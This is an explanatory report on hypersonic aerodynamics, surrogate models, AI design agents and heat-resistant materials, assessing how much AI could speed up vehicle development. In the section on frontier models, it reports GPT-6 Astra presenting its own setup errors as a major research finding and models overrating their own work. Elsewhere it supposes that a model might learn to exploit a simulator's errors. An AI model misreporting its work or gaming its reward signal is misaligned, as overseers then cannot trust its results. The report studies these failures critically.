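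Most industrial work uses a method that needs even less computation. It calculates only the average flow and estimates the effect of all the turbulence with formulas fitted to past measurements. These formulas can be inaccurate for flows unlike the ones they were fitted to.

Even a calculation that leaves out turbulence can be slow. *Learning 3D Hypersonic Flow with Physics-Enhanced Neural Fields* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, Innocenzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated NASA's Orion capsule at Mach 5 and a Reynolds number of about 97 million. Although the simulations assumed smooth flow and no chemical reactions in the air, each angle of flight took about 130 hours on 128 processor cores. Optimising a shape can take tens to thousands of such runs, so engineers train surrogate models to approximate their results.

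A much better reasoner could gain a lot here. Yang and Griffin's own result is a small example. An earlier estimate assumed that the grid must be equally fine at every height above the surface, but they let it become coarser further out, where the smallest eddies are larger. A tenfold increase in the Reynolds number then takes about 110 times as many grid points, compared with about 440 under the earlier estimate. The improvement needed no experiment or new hardware, yet Yang and Griffin noted that most simulations still used less efficient grids. AI that writes good software could put many such ideas into practice.

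An advanced AI could also look for better formulas for the small eddies and check them against direct simulations at lower Reynolds numbers, without a laboratory. No direct simulations exist at the Reynolds numbers of real vehicles, so some measurements would still be necessary. But turbulence is the closest to mathematics of all the problems in hypersonic aerodynamics, and the main limit on progress is computing power.

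### Hot air and surfaces need measured inputs

At high speed, a calculation that treats air as a simple gas can get the heating wrong even if it solves the equations of motion accurately. *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates* (Shukla, Redding and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In a simple gas at Mach 10, the absolute temperature rises about 20-fold across a shock wave that meets the flow head-on, so cold air would reach nearly 6,000 kelvins. But almost all oxygen molecules have split into atoms by 4,000 kelvins, and splitting them absorbs energy. The simple calculation leaves out this absorption and overestimates the temperature, so it also gets the position of the shock and the heat reaching the surface wrong.

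Shukla and colleagues instead tracked five ingredients of hot air: oxygen and nitrogen molecules, their separate atoms, and nitric oxide. They also used two temperatures, because the vibration of the molecules takes time to catch up with their motion. A calculation like this needs a rate for every reaction. Chemists commonly write the rate as

k = A Tⁿ e^(−E/RT)

where T is the temperature, E is the energy barrier to the reaction, R is the gas constant, and A and n are numbers that have to come from experiments or from quantum mechanics. The exponential makes the rate very sensitive to temperature. For splitting oxygen molecules, E/R is about 59,000 kelvins, so warming the air from 4,000 to 4,400 kelvins makes the exponential part almost four times as large. An error in the temperature therefore causes a much larger error in the chemistry, which feeds back into the temperature.

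The behavior of a vehicle's surface is harder to calculate than that of the air around it. When two oxygen atoms recombine on a hot surface, they release the energy that split them, and some of it heats the vehicle. How often this happens depends on the material, its temperature and how the hot air has already changed it. In training material on the Orion capsule, NASA engineers working on it list chemical reactions between gas and surface among the main difficulties in calculating its heating, along with turbulence, wakes and radiation.

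Better reasoning could improve our understanding of much of the chemistry of air. In principle, chemists can calculate the reaction rates of small molecules from quantum mechanics, and they already do so for some. An AI could extend those calculations and reanalyse decades of old experiments to look for rates that fit all of them. It could also work out which inputs matter most. If the heating of a vehicle depends strongly on three rates and hardly at all on thirty others, laboratories need to measure only the three.

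This approach works less well for surfaces, because quantum calculations describe an ideal crystal, while a real vehicle's surface has pores, impurities and an oxide layer that grows during flight. Manufacturing affects all three. Engineers can instead assume that every atom reaching the surface recombines there, which gives an upper limit on this kind of heating, but the vehicle then probably carries more protection than it needs. They can safely remove the excess only after testing samples of the finished material in hot, reactive air.

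Flight data can show which inputs need correcting. NASA put heat and pressure sensors on the rocket that launched the first Artemis mission in 2022, then used the measurements to revise its heating models where necessary. The changes included new models of the exhaust plumes and new criteria for boundary-layer transition, both derived from flight data (NASA, 2024).

### Transition depends on the vehicle and the sky

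Boundary-layer transition, the change from smooth to turbulent flow, is the hardest of the three problems to solve by reasoning alone. *The Boundary Layer Transition (BOLT) Flight Experiment* (Wheaton, 2022) reports that turbulent flow can heat a surface many times as much as smooth flow, and that transition also affects drag, control and engine performance.

On a smooth surface, transition usually starts with faint disturbances in the air, such as sound, which set off waves in the boundary layer. Some of these waves grow as they travel along the vehicle. A simple theory describes the growth as

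A = A₀e^N

where A₀ is the strength of the wave at the start, A is its strength further along and N measures how much it has grown. The flow turns turbulent once A is large enough. Engineers can calculate N fairly well from the shape of the vehicle and the flow around it. They cannot calculate A₀ that way, because it depends on the disturbances in the air.

In this theory, a wrong guess about disturbances in the air shifts the point where the flow is predicted to turn turbulent. If disturbances in flight start out ten times weaker than in a wind tunnel, N has to be about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) larger before the flow turns turbulent. If N rose by 1 for every 10 centimetres of surface (an invented figure), the flow would turn turbulent 23 centimetres further back in flight than in the tunnel, and that strip would heat up far less than the tunnel test suggested.

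Published comparisons support this. *A Review of the Design of Cone-Cylinder-Flare Geometries for Stability Analyses* (2025) reports tests of a research model in a Mach 6 tunnel, where sensors detected growing waves at about 70 and 75 kilohertz. The calculated frequencies were only slightly lower. The strength of the starting disturbance is the weak point, even in a direct simulation. In *Discontinuous Galerkin Methods for Hypersonic Flows* (2023), the simulation matched measurements of a shock wave striking a flat plate only after the researchers added a large artificial disturbance, which they think was needed because the walls of the real tunnel made so much noise.

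Ordinary wind tunnels can reach the Reynolds numbers of flight, but their noise changes how the airflow becomes turbulent. Quiet tunnels are closer to the calm of the upper atmosphere but usually can't match the other conditions of flight.

Roughness is a further difficulty because a bump or step can trigger turbulence long before the natural waves have grown large. Different mechanisms can also act on one vehicle at once. In HIFiRE, an earlier series of research flights, three kinds of instability could each cause transition on different parts of the vehicle, depending on its angle and the flow.

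Designers have therefore relied on rules of thumb fitted to past tests. *Predicting Hypersonic Boundary-Layer Transition on Complex Geometries* (Choudhari, Hein and colleagues, 2026) reports a NATO research group's finding that these rules have been checked only on particular shapes in limited conditions and are very uncertain elsewhere. NASA developed one such rule for the Space Shuttle from wind-tunnel tests of surface roughness, then flew an experiment to find out how uncertain it was (Berry, Berger and colleagues, *Flight Experiment Verification of Shuttle Boundary Layer Transition Prediction Tool*).

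A better reasoner would have several ways to make progress:

- It could get more from existing measurements. *Observation-infused simulations of high-speed boundary layer transition* (2020) works backwards from sensor readings to find the disturbances that must have entered a wind tunnel. The paper warns that doing the same for flight may be intractable for now, because it would require an accurate simulation of the atmosphere along the route.
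- It could prepare for the worst case. *Nonlinearly most unstable route to high-speed boundary-layer turbulence* (2018) calculates which disturbance of a given energy would make the flow turbulent soonest. A vehicle that can survive that disturbance can survive any other of the same energy, but designers still have to know how strong disturbances in the sky can be.
- It could remove the uncertainty by design. NASA's Hyper-X research aircraft had small ramps ahead of the engine inlet to make the flow turbulent on purpose, since smooth flow there could break away from the surface and stall the engine. The designers then knew where the flow would be turbulent, and accepted the extra heating.

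Even with these methods, someone has to measure the state of the air and the hot surface, or the designer has to allow for a wide range of possible conditions.

### How well predictions match real flights

The best recent evidence comes from BOLT, a programme of three research flights on small rockets, sponsored by the US Air Force's basic research office. Researchers chose a vehicle with concave surfaces and swept edges because that shape would test the limits of existing prediction methods.

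The calculations got the overall flow pattern right. According to the programme's review paper, quoted by the American Ceramic Society, they predicted long vortices running from front to back, which researchers then measured in quiet tunnels and confirmed in both successful flights. In *Shock-induced heating and transition to turbulence in a hypersonic boundary layer* (2020), a simulation with 518 million cells also reproduced the streaks of heating that appeared on a one-third-scale model at Mach 6, particularly near the centreline.

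The second flight, in March 2022, tested predictions of when surface roughness causes turbulence. One side of the vehicle was smooth and the other had three small bumps. Engineers used wind tunnel tests and calculations to size the bumps so that all three would begin to cause turbulence downstream at a Reynolds number of 2.5 million. *BOLT-2 Roughness Side Flight Data Results and Analysis* (Berry, Broslawski and colleagues, 2024) reports that all three took effect at almost the same moment, both on the way up and on the way down. The first signs of turbulence appeared at a Reynolds number of about 1.9 million, roughly a quarter below the design figure. Because the rocket was climbing and falling so fast, the difference was only about a second of flight.

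Accidental roughness was harder to predict. The vehicle had a nickel nose and a steel body, which expand by different amounts when hot. Engineers expected the resulting step at the joint to be too small to matter. In flight, the air over one part of the smooth side turned turbulent early, probably because the step was largest there, though still only about the thickness of a sheet of paper. Berry and colleagues also found a difference between the two sides, near the centreline, that none of the known steps could explain. They suggest measuring such steps during future flights and calculating the effect of small changes in the vehicle's angle.

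An AI with the same data might solve that puzzle, but some measurements are missing. All the working pressure sensors of one type on the rough side failed within ten seconds of launch. The pressure sensors that survived gave different transition times from the temperature sensors, for reasons that remain unknown.

The third flight reached Mach 7.2 over the Norwegian Sea in September 2024. Wheaton, who led the experiment, said in Johns Hopkins APL's *Global Partners to Highlight BOLT Hypersonic Experiment Success* (2026) that it showed transition behaves differently in flight than in an ordinary tunnel. The flight repeated an experiment that had failed in 2021, when the rocket began to spiral shortly after its first stage separated. The team used detailed models to trace the failure to an interaction between the vehicle's uneven shape and its spin. No new physics was involved, so a better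 reasoner might have foreseen the problem and saved the three years between the attempts. But the team had data from the failed launch and already knew there was a fault to look for, which made it easier to find.

Ivett Leyva, who started the programme, says in Texas A&M University's *Cracking the code of hypersonic flight* (2026) that researchers can now test new prediction methods against the flight data. An AI could do this without waiting for another launch. But the data cover only versions of a single shape, so a method that matches them might still fail on a different shape.

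Improving one part of a calculation also does little to reduce the total uncertainty if a much larger source of error remains. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose, using invented figures, that turbulence formulas and surface chemistry each contribute an uncertainty of 10% to a heating estimate, and transition contributes 30%. The total is then about 33%. A perfect turbulence calculation would reduce it only to about 32%, while halving the uncertainty from transition would reduce it to about 21%. The same reasoning applies to any design in which one source of error is much larger than the others. The greatest benefit of better calculations may therefore be to show which measurement to make next.

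### Limits that no design removes

Some limits would remain even if predictions were perfect. At a given air density, drag rises with the square of speed, so the energy a vehicle loses each second rises with the cube, as does heating. Physicists writing in Scientific American calculated that a glider at Mach 20 loses energy 8,000 times as fast as it would at Mach 1.

At speeds well below those of a satellite, a glider needs lift equal to its weight to stay level. Its drag is then its weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio at any height, so flying higher does not get rid of drag. An unpowered glider has only the energy its rocket gave it, and it loses some of that with every kilometre. A better shape can slow the loss. Raising the lift-to-drag ratio from 2.6 to 6 would cut drag by more than half, if designers could build such a vehicle. A cruise missile can replace the lost energy by burning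 fuel, but it has to carry the fuel.

Speed also fixes how much energy the oncoming air brings with it. At 3 kilometres per second, or about Mach 10, each kilogram of air carries 4.5 million joules relative to the vehicle. That is more than enough to heat a kilogram of water from room temperature and boil it all away. Designers can influence how much of this energy reaches the surface, and where. Shukla and colleagues use a standard approximation for the heating q at the tip of the nose:

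q ∝ v³√(ρ/r)

where v is speed, ρ is the density of the air and r is the radius of the nose. Making the nose four times as blunt halves the heating at the tip, but it also increases drag. An AI could find the best compromise for a given purpose much faster than people can, but it would still have to accept more of one to get less of the other.

The vehicle can absorb the heat that reaches its surface, which requires mass, or let some of the surface burn away, which changes its shape. It can also radiate the heat, but then it glows brightly in the infrared. According to calculations in Scientific American, US satellites could already detect and track gliders by this glow at most hypersonic speeds.

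## Experiments with AI tools for aerodynamic design

Finding the best compromise between drag, heating and range requires comparing many designs, and one accurate calculation can take a large computer days. To speed this up, some researchers train neural networks to approximate the calculations. Others use language models to do an engineer's work of setting up the calculations and deciding what to try next. The neural networks have made some individual calculations thousands of times faster, but results with language models have been more mixed.

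### How engineers train and search a surrogate model

To build a surrogate model, engineers describe a family of shapes with a few numbers, such as lengths and angles. They run conventional simulations for a sample of the shapes, then train a neural network to predict the results from the numbers. They keep some simulations out of the training to check the network's predictions. If the errors are small, they use the network to assess thousands of other shapes in the family and run conventional simulations only for the best.

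Some surrogates predict a single figure, such as drag. Others predict the whole flow, so engineers can work out whatever quantity they need afterwards. Shukla and colleagues used a common kind that treats the flow as a weighted sum of patterns:

q(x; s) = b₁(s)φ₁(x) + b₂(s)φ₂(x) + …

Here q is a quantity such as temperature at position x around shape s. One network learns the patterns φ, which are the same for every shape. Another learns the weights b, which set how much each pattern contributes for a particular shape. After training, predicting the flow around a new shape takes little more than multiplying and adding.

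A design search usually has conflicting goals. A design is Pareto-optimal if no other design is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. A surrogate can find these designs quickly, but someone still has to choose among them. In one example from Shukla and colleagues, three standard ways of combining the same equally weighted goals gave recommended flight angles that differed by up to eight degrees.

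### Speed and accuracy in hypersonic flow

In a paper published in October 2026, Shukla and colleagues trained a surrogate model on simulations of 37 shapes, with the chemistry of hot air included. When they left one shape at a time out of the training and predicted its results, the errors were 1.16% for drag, 1.62% for average heating and 5.29% for peak heating. They then used the surrogate to assess 1,001 shapes in about three minutes on one processor.

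The three minutes exclude the simulations that supplied the training data. With those included, the search took 37 slow calculations instead of 1,001, or about 27 times fewer. The shapes also differed in only one number, so an engineer could probably have found similar trends by drawing smooth curves through the 37 results. Surrogates save more computation when designers vary many numbers at once, but they then need more training data.

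Peak heating was the hardest quantity to predict because it depends on one small spot, while errors in drag and average heating partly cancel across the surface. The search found 200 Pareto-optimal designs whose peak heating differed by only 4.42%, which is less than the surrogate's error, so ranking them by its predictions could put them in the wrong order. Shukla and colleagues reported peak heating but did not use it to choose designs.

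An average error can also hide mistakes in the places that matter. In another of their simulations, about 51 million grid points filled the air around a vehicle and only 267,000 lay on its surface, where all the drag and heating act. A network trained to minimize the average error over all these points would give the surface only about 1/190 of the total weight. They trained separate networks for the surface to avoid this.

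That vehicle had a fixed shape, and only its angle to the flow varied. The surrogate assessed 561 angles in 220 seconds on one processor, while one conventional solution took 20 hours on 1,024 processor cores. The surrogate was trained on 29 such solutions. If they all took about as long, producing the training data required roughly 600,000 core-hours.

A March 2026 study by Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues used a surrogate model to predict the flow around the Orion capsule. The surrogate took less than five seconds on eight graphics processors, compared with 130 hours for the conventional simulation. That is 93,600 times faster, though on different hardware. The study trained the surrogate on eight flight angles and tested it on two others. Because the capsule's shape never changed, the surrogate cannot compare shapes.

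The Orion study also roughly halved its network's error without any new simulations by building in two known facts: air touching a surface does not move relative to it, and the simulations held the surface at a fixed temperature. The network was less accurate outside the range of its training. When the researchers left the two highest or the two lowest angles out of training and tested it on those, its average squared error was about three times as large as in the main test. They expect engineers to follow its quick predictions with conventional simulations and then wind-tunnel tests.

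Speed may be most useful for estimating uncertainty, which can take thousands of simulations. In *Accelerating Bayesian inverse design in computational fluid dynamics using neural operators*, Tiwari and San (2026) inferred the shape of a nozzle from noisy measurements of the flow inside it. With a surrogate in place of the conventional solver, they got similar estimates of the shape and its uncertainty more than 1,000 times faster. Their flow model was one-dimensional, so the problem was far easier than flow around a vehicle. But a designer who could do the same for a glider would know much sooner which unknown quantity to measure.

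### Why unfamiliar shapes defeat surrogates

A surrogate's training data provides evidence only about similar shapes, and a search for better designs tends to move away from those shapes. In *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries*, Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,405 wing sections that optimisation programs had tried. They found that 99.6% were further from the nearest training shapes than 99% of the training shapes were from their own neighbours.

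Searching also favours designs that the surrogate overrates. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good and the surrogate's random errors have a standard deviation of 3%. On average, the design with the highest predicted score will look almost 10% better than it is. With a million designs, the figure is nearly 15%. A faster search that covers more designs can therefore make the top predicted score less reliable, unless the surrogate also becomes more accurate.

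Much smaller errors matter when a design is close to a limit. In one of the searches by Lei and colleagues, a wing section's tendency to pitch was just within the limit according to the surrogate but just outside it according to a conventional simulation, although the two values differed by only about half a percent.

A surrogate's predictions can be physically impossible when a design is far from its training data. Lei and colleagues used a surrogate trained on ordinary aircraft wing sections to help design a small aircraft for Mars, where the air is very thin. For one candidate it predicted negative drag, which would mean the air was pulling the aircraft forwards. Only four of the six searches that relied on the surrogate alone produced an acceptable design.

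### Correcting the surrogate with a conventional solver

Lei and colleagues dealt with this problem in August 2026 by using the surrogate's prediction as the starting point for a conventional calculation. The solver looks for a flow U that satisfies

R(U) = 0

where R, the residual, measures how far U is from satisfying the equations of motion. They used a version of Newton's method, which replaces the equations near the current guess with a simpler linear approximation, solves that, moves to the answer and repeats. Close to the solution, each step roughly squares the error. An error of 0.01 becomes about 0.0001 and then 0.00000001. From a poor starting point, the method can stall or move away from the solution.

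A surrogate's prediction may be too inaccurate to use as the final answer but still close enough to give a solver a starting point. The residual then shows whether the solver has converged, even for a shape that nobody has simulated before. This removes much of the danger of relying on a network outside its training data.

The gains were smaller than those of a surrogate alone but more dependable:

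| Task | Conventional solver | Hybrid | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow around a wing section | About 10 seconds | Under 2 seconds | 5.8 times |
| Flow around a whole wing | About 8 minutes | About 1.5 minutes | 5.2 times |
| Optimising a section, correcting every candidate | 14.1 hours | About 2.1 hours | 6.7 times |
| Optimising a section, correcting the four most promising candidates in each round | 14.1 hours | 0.8 hours | 17.3 times |

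The fastest option's final designs had slightly more drag than those from the search that corrected every candidate. For the Mars aircraft, all six searches that corrected every candidate produced acceptable designs. Their average lift-to-drag ratio was 27.9, compared with 28.1 for searches that used only the conventional solver.

These times also exclude the training simulations, but the hybrid needs relatively few. With about 1,000, or 1% of the full set, it still solved the flow around a wing section in 2.9 seconds. A bigger uncertainty is whether the speed-up would carry over to hypersonic flight. The optimisation and timing results in the table are for transonic flow, near the speed of sound, where air molecules do not break apart. Reactions in hot air make the equations harder to solve, and Newton's method might then need a better starting point. A small residual also does not rule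 out errors in the equations themselves, such as those in the turbulence formulas.

### Language models as designers

A surrogate predicts only the quantities its builders chose. Engineers also have to pick designs worth testing, notice when a calculation has gone wrong and decide what to change. *LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025) tested language models on this kind of work with hobby rockets. The models chose a commercial motor, materials and dimensions. A flight simulator then scored each rocket on how close it came to a target altitude, and on its strength, drift, cost and landing speed.

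The general models of the time started well but improved slowly. The best of them, Claude 3.7, levelled off at 75.73 over 30 attempts. A person with several years' experience of student rocket competitions scored 76.57 by the fifth attempt. On a harder task, the person led the best general model by about 20 points.

Simonds then trained a much smaller model by reinforcement learning. The model proposed many rockets, the simulator scored them, and the training made high-scoring choices more likely. The small model scored 79.98 on the altitude task, beating the person and the larger models. This result fits Reed's argument that skill comes from practice with a reliable signal of success.

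Nobody built the winning rockets, and one hobbyist is a weak standard for judging human engineers. The simulator, however, had predicted peak altitude with errors of less than 2% on several real flights. Predictions of heating on a new hypersonic shape are much less reliable. A model similarly trained on a hypersonic simulator might learn to exploit the simulator's errors, just as a search favours designs that a surrogate model overrates.

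*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, November 2026) set a more realistic problem. An AI agent had to design aircraft wings for flight just below the speed of sound, choosing 38 numbers for each wing. It could consult a surrogate up to 4,096 times, at about a second each, and run 32 full simulations one after another, at an average of about 30 processor-core hours each. It could also write its own analysis programs.

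Across all the methods tested, 4,009 of 6,629 simulation requests returned no score. In about two-thirds of these failures, the software could not build an acceptable grid around the wing, which left the designer not knowing how well the wing would fly. The surrogate often gave such wings high scores because it had been trained only on simulations that worked.

The agent's best wings were about as good as those from conventional optimisation programs. The table compares their average lift-to-drag ratios after 32 simulations. For each load, it lists the best conventional program that found a usable wing in all ten of its runs.

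| Load on the wing | AI agent | Best reliable conventional program |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 18.2 | 17.5 |
| Medium | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| High | 30.2 | 31.6 |

The agent was ahead earlier in the search. After four simulations at medium load, its wings averaged 31.1, against 28.7 for the conventional program that later caught up. Good judgement may therefore reduce the number of tests needed when a designer can run only a few. The evidence is weak, because the agent and the program started with different information and the agent had consulted the surrogate more often.

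Yang and colleagues also tested whether more deliberation would help the agent. One version wrote a reflection after every result, and another compared four plans before each step. After four simulations, the original agent had recommended usable wings in 29 of 30 runs, the reflective version in 30 and the planning version in 28. Neither addition consistently improved the wings. All three versions used the same language model, with ten runs for each load, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. It still gives a reason to doubt that more deliberation always makes up for a shortage of simulation results.

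The conventional programs benefited more from using failed simulations to alter their later proposals. At medium load, a program that did this found a usable wing in all ten runs, compared with four runs for a program that worked through a fixed list of promising designs.

### Simulations that run but give the wrong answer

An AI agent that sets up its own simulations can make mistakes that don't show up in a score. A simulation with the wrong turbulence model or boundary conditions may still run to the end and produce a plausible picture of a flow that would not occur.

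Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EasyFoam*, measured how often this happens. They gave AI agents written instructions for simulations in OpenFOAM, a free CFD program, and checked three things. The simulation had to finish, its numbers had to be stable and consistent, and the quantities the user had asked for had to fall within set limits. Their own agent did best:

| Set of tasks | Finished | Sound numbers | Required quantities correct | Passed everything |
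|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing set (126 tasks) | 123 | 94 | 55 | 52 |
| Harder set (100 tasks) | 72 | 62 | 7 | 6 |

Three earlier agents passed none of the harder tasks, which included shock waves, rotating pumps and flow around a car. On the existing set, Foam-Agent finished 75 tasks and passed 5, while ChatCFD finished 44 and passed 21, so ranking them by finished simulations would have put the wrong agent first. Yin and colleagues point out that a simulation that passes every check may still be physically wrong.

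Published success rates also depend heavily on the test. *EasyFoam* reports that ChatCFD finished 35% of the existing set. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (2026) cites ChatCFD's own evaluation, where ChatCFD finished 82.1% of its simulations and scored 68.1% for physical fidelity. That evaluation used different tasks, mostly from tutorials and a public wiki.

Progress on these tasks has been quick, and the choice of language model matters. In January 2026, *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* reported a success rate of 44% on 16 simulation tasks written by experts, up from a best of 25%. In February 2026, *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* compared two models on four cases that needed a new grid around an obstacle. GPT-5.2 completed the simulations, while MiniMax-M2.1 repeatedly failed to make the shape and the grid.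 All the agents that Yin and colleagues compared ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the strongest models of late 2026 might pass more of the harder tasks.

### Frontier models on real research work

Epoch AI has tested stronger models on a wider range of work, though none of it was aerodynamics. In November 2026, Hong gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly and graded the results as if an employee had submitted them (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

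The weaknesses Hong found would cause problems in a development programme. The models recycled known ideas and tended to stay with their first attempt. They had trouble recognising which findings were important and rated their own work above better work by people. They did better on some well-defined analysis, where two Claude models matched the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

In an earlier round of the same tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other language models. It set the models' text limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. An agent that made the same kind of mistake in a wing simulation could reject a good wing because it had set up the simulation grid badly.

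Inventing a new method seems to be even harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently discovered. The agents ran their own experiments, using thousands of dollars' worth of computer time, and achieved at most 15% of the human technique's improvement. The comparison covered a single technique in machine learning, where experiments are quick and need no laboratory.

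AI was producing major mathematical proofs in the same months, but those can be tested with a proof checker. No equivalent tool can detect when a model has chosen the wrong experiment or missed the main point of the data. The gap may not last, since Epoch has already dropped basic chart-making from its tests after a model could usually do it in one try.

### From faster searches to faster projects

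Surrogates and hybrid solvers speed up searches inside a simulator, but their accuracy is measured against conventional simulations. If a simulation underestimates heating by a hypothetical 20%, a surrogate that matches it within 1% will also be about 20% too low. Only a comparison with a ground test or a flight can reveal the error.

The effect on a project's schedule is also much smaller than the headline speed-ups. The fastest hybrid search saved about 13 hours. An engineer who ran one such search every week for a year would save about 29 days of computing, but only the days that held up the rest of the project would count towards the share c in the speed-up formula. The benefit would be larger if quick searches let engineers consider designs they would otherwise have skipped or find faults before building anything.

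None of these aerodynamic studies measured whether AI tools made a project finish sooner. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows one way to do this. METR, which evaluates AI models, randomly assigned people to work on the same software problem with either an older or a newer model. People with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot compared two models rather than work with and without AI, and the task needed only a computer. An aerodynamic version could give teams the same design requirement and the same workshop and wind-tunnel hours, randomly assign AI tools to half of them, and measure how long each team takes to produce a physical model that passes its tests.

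## Finding and making materials that survive the heat

A shape that does well in a simulation is useful only if engineers can build it from materials that last the whole flight. Peters, Zhang and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Materials design for hypersonics* that the limits of existing materials have held back new vehicles, particularly their heat protection and air-breathing engines. AI can now propose new compounds far faster than laboratories can make them, but turning a compound into a reliable part still takes years, much of that spent on manufacturing and testing.

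### Why ordinary metals are not enough

Aluminium and nickel alloys suit parts that stay below about 800°C, according to Peters and colleagues, but the leading edges of a fast glider get much hotter. Tungsten and a few other metals stay fairly stiff at far higher temperatures, but oxygen damages them at temperatures well below 1,000°C. Metal can still work on slower or shorter flights. The skin of the X-15, an American rocket plane of the 1960s, absorbed some of the heat and radiated the rest. The Mach 7 version of NASA's X-43A research aircraft had nickel-alloy control surfaces, but the Mach 10 version needed coated carbon-carbon ones.

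Carbon-carbon consists of carbon fibres held together by more carbon. It is light and keeps its strength up to about 2,000°C if no oxygen reaches it. Ceramics that combine a metal with carbon, boron or nitrogen have some of the highest melting points known, but a solid block of one is heavy and brittle. Engineers therefore prefer to use them as coatings, or to put fibres inside them to make a ceramic-matrix composite. The fibres tend to deflect cracks instead of letting them run straight through the part.

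Engine parts are harder to protect. A leading edge can radiate heat to its surroundings, whereas the walls inside a scramjet mostly radiate onto each other. Water vapour in the burning gas also changes how the walls oxidise. Above about Mach 6 the engine needs active cooling, often by its own fuel, so the material has to withstand burning gas on one side and much cooler fuel on the other.

### How a promising material fails

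A high melting point is a poor guide to whether a part will survive. Peters and colleagues simulated a sharp leading edge at more than 300 combinations of speed and altitude, without modeling oxidation. Four of the materials got too hot, and eight others failed because uneven heating stressed them beyond their strength. Those eight included several ceramics with extremely high melting points.

A simple formula explains why. If a piece of material cannot expand freely, heating it produces a stress of roughly

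σ = EαΔT

where E is the material's stiffness, α is how much it expands per degree and ΔT is the rise in temperature. The tip of a leading edge can be 1,000 degrees hotter than material four millimetres behind it, so the hot part pushes hard against the cooler part. Ceramics are very stiff, which makes the stress large, and they crack where a metal would bend.

Carbon-carbon can also fail by oxidising, which starts in air at about 370°C, so it depends on its coating. Many coatings protect it by forming a glassy layer that seals small gaps, but this layer evaporates or flows away if it gets hot enough. The coating and the carbon also expand by different amounts, so repeated heating and cooling can crack the coating and let oxygen in, even if each material would have survived on its own.

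Joints between different materials have the same problem with expansion. Fixing one weakness can also create another. For example, pores help some ceramics cope with sudden heating, but in carbon-carbon they let oxygen in. An AI that searched only for a high melting point or high strength could therefore recommend a material that fails quickly in flight.

Designers often avoid these risks by choosing materials that have already flown. Orion and SpaceX's Starship still rely on a type of insulating tile developed for the Space Shuttle 50 years ago. Peters and colleagues attribute much of this caution to a shortage of measurements of newer materials between 500 and 2,000°C. They add that the existing data are often in formats that computer programs cannot easily use. AI could probably convert these data quickly, but someone would still have to take the missing measurements.

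### From a prediction to a qualified part

A new material usually begins as a prediction that certain elements will form a stable compound. A laboratory then makes a small sample, often a powder, and checks whether it is the predicted compound. Next, researchers make larger, denser pieces to measure strength, thermal expansion and resistance to oxidation. Manufacturers then have to make the material in the size and shape of a real part and show, through qualification, that they can do so reliably.

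The National Research Council's *Materials Development Assessment* (2011) gives typical development times for materials used in US military aircraft and rocket engines. Predicting a material and making the first samples are mostly part of basic research. The time for manufacturing development is the council's total with that stage minus its total without it.

| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Basic research | 3–5 years |
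| Applied research | 3–5 years |
| Advanced development and larger trials | About 3 years |
| Manufacturing development | About 5 years |
| Total | 14–18 years or longer |

If AI completed the basic research instantly and changed nothing else, the total would fall to 11–13 years, a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.4 times. Vaia, Iannacchione and Rollett (2025) likewise argue in *Revolutionizing Materials Science and Technology to Secure Our Future* that using AI and robotic laboratories to speed up individual steps does not automatically speed up the whole process. They say the traditional process takes 15 to 20 years or more, while designing and producing a modern product takes one to three years.

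Other estimates are as long or longer. *Materials Matter* (2026), a paper from the German aerospace industry association BDLI, says that 20 years from concept to industrial maturity is not uncommon. In one case study, Argonne National Laboratory found a lag of about 30 years between a material's invention and its qualification. The laboratory says that long-term testing is often the largest cause of delay.

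Missile parts might need less time than these figures suggest. An aircraft engine has to work for thousands of hours, but a missile flies once, for minutes, so its designers can ignore slow changes such as the stretching of a hot part under load. Improving a familiar material is also faster than introducing a new one. The National Research Council estimates that a modified material takes five to eight years to introduce in a critical part and three to five years in a less critical one. An AI that found a better version of carbon-carbon could therefore affect missiles sooner than one that discovered a new ceramic.

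Qualification takes so many tests partly for statistical reasons. The National Academies describe a process in which engineers set requirements, write a plan for controlling manufacture, and test enough samples to establish the minimum strength a designer can assume. Suppose they want to be 95% confident that at least 99% of specimens are stronger than the weakest one they tested. If they assume nothing about how strength varies, the number of specimens n has to satisfy

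0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which requires 299 specimens. Being equally confident about only 90% of specimens requires 29. Engineers may have to repeat the tests at several temperatures, and a change to the manufacturing process can make the old results unusable.

With better reasoning, engineers can get the same confidence from fewer specimens if they know how strength varies and what causes the variation. But they first need evidence that their model of the variation is right, and a small set of tests may not include any very weak specimens, because these are rare.

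### Predicted compounds and robotic laboratories

AI has made the most progress at the start of this process. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted about 380,000 new stable compounds. Finding that many at the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year would have taken more than a century, according to *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025). The paper, written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, names hypersonic missiles among the uses of materials discovery. However, "stable" here means only that a compound should not break down into other compounds. Engineers would still need to find out whether it will crack, resist hot oxygen or be practical to make.

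A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, tried to close the gap between predicting materials and making them. In 2023 its builders reported that it had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 in 17 days. Other scientists doubted that all 41 were new and correctly identified. In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues removed one compound that had been in the system's training data. They rechecked the other 40 by hand, confirmed 36 and found the evidence for four inconclusive. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction system, not necessarily to science.

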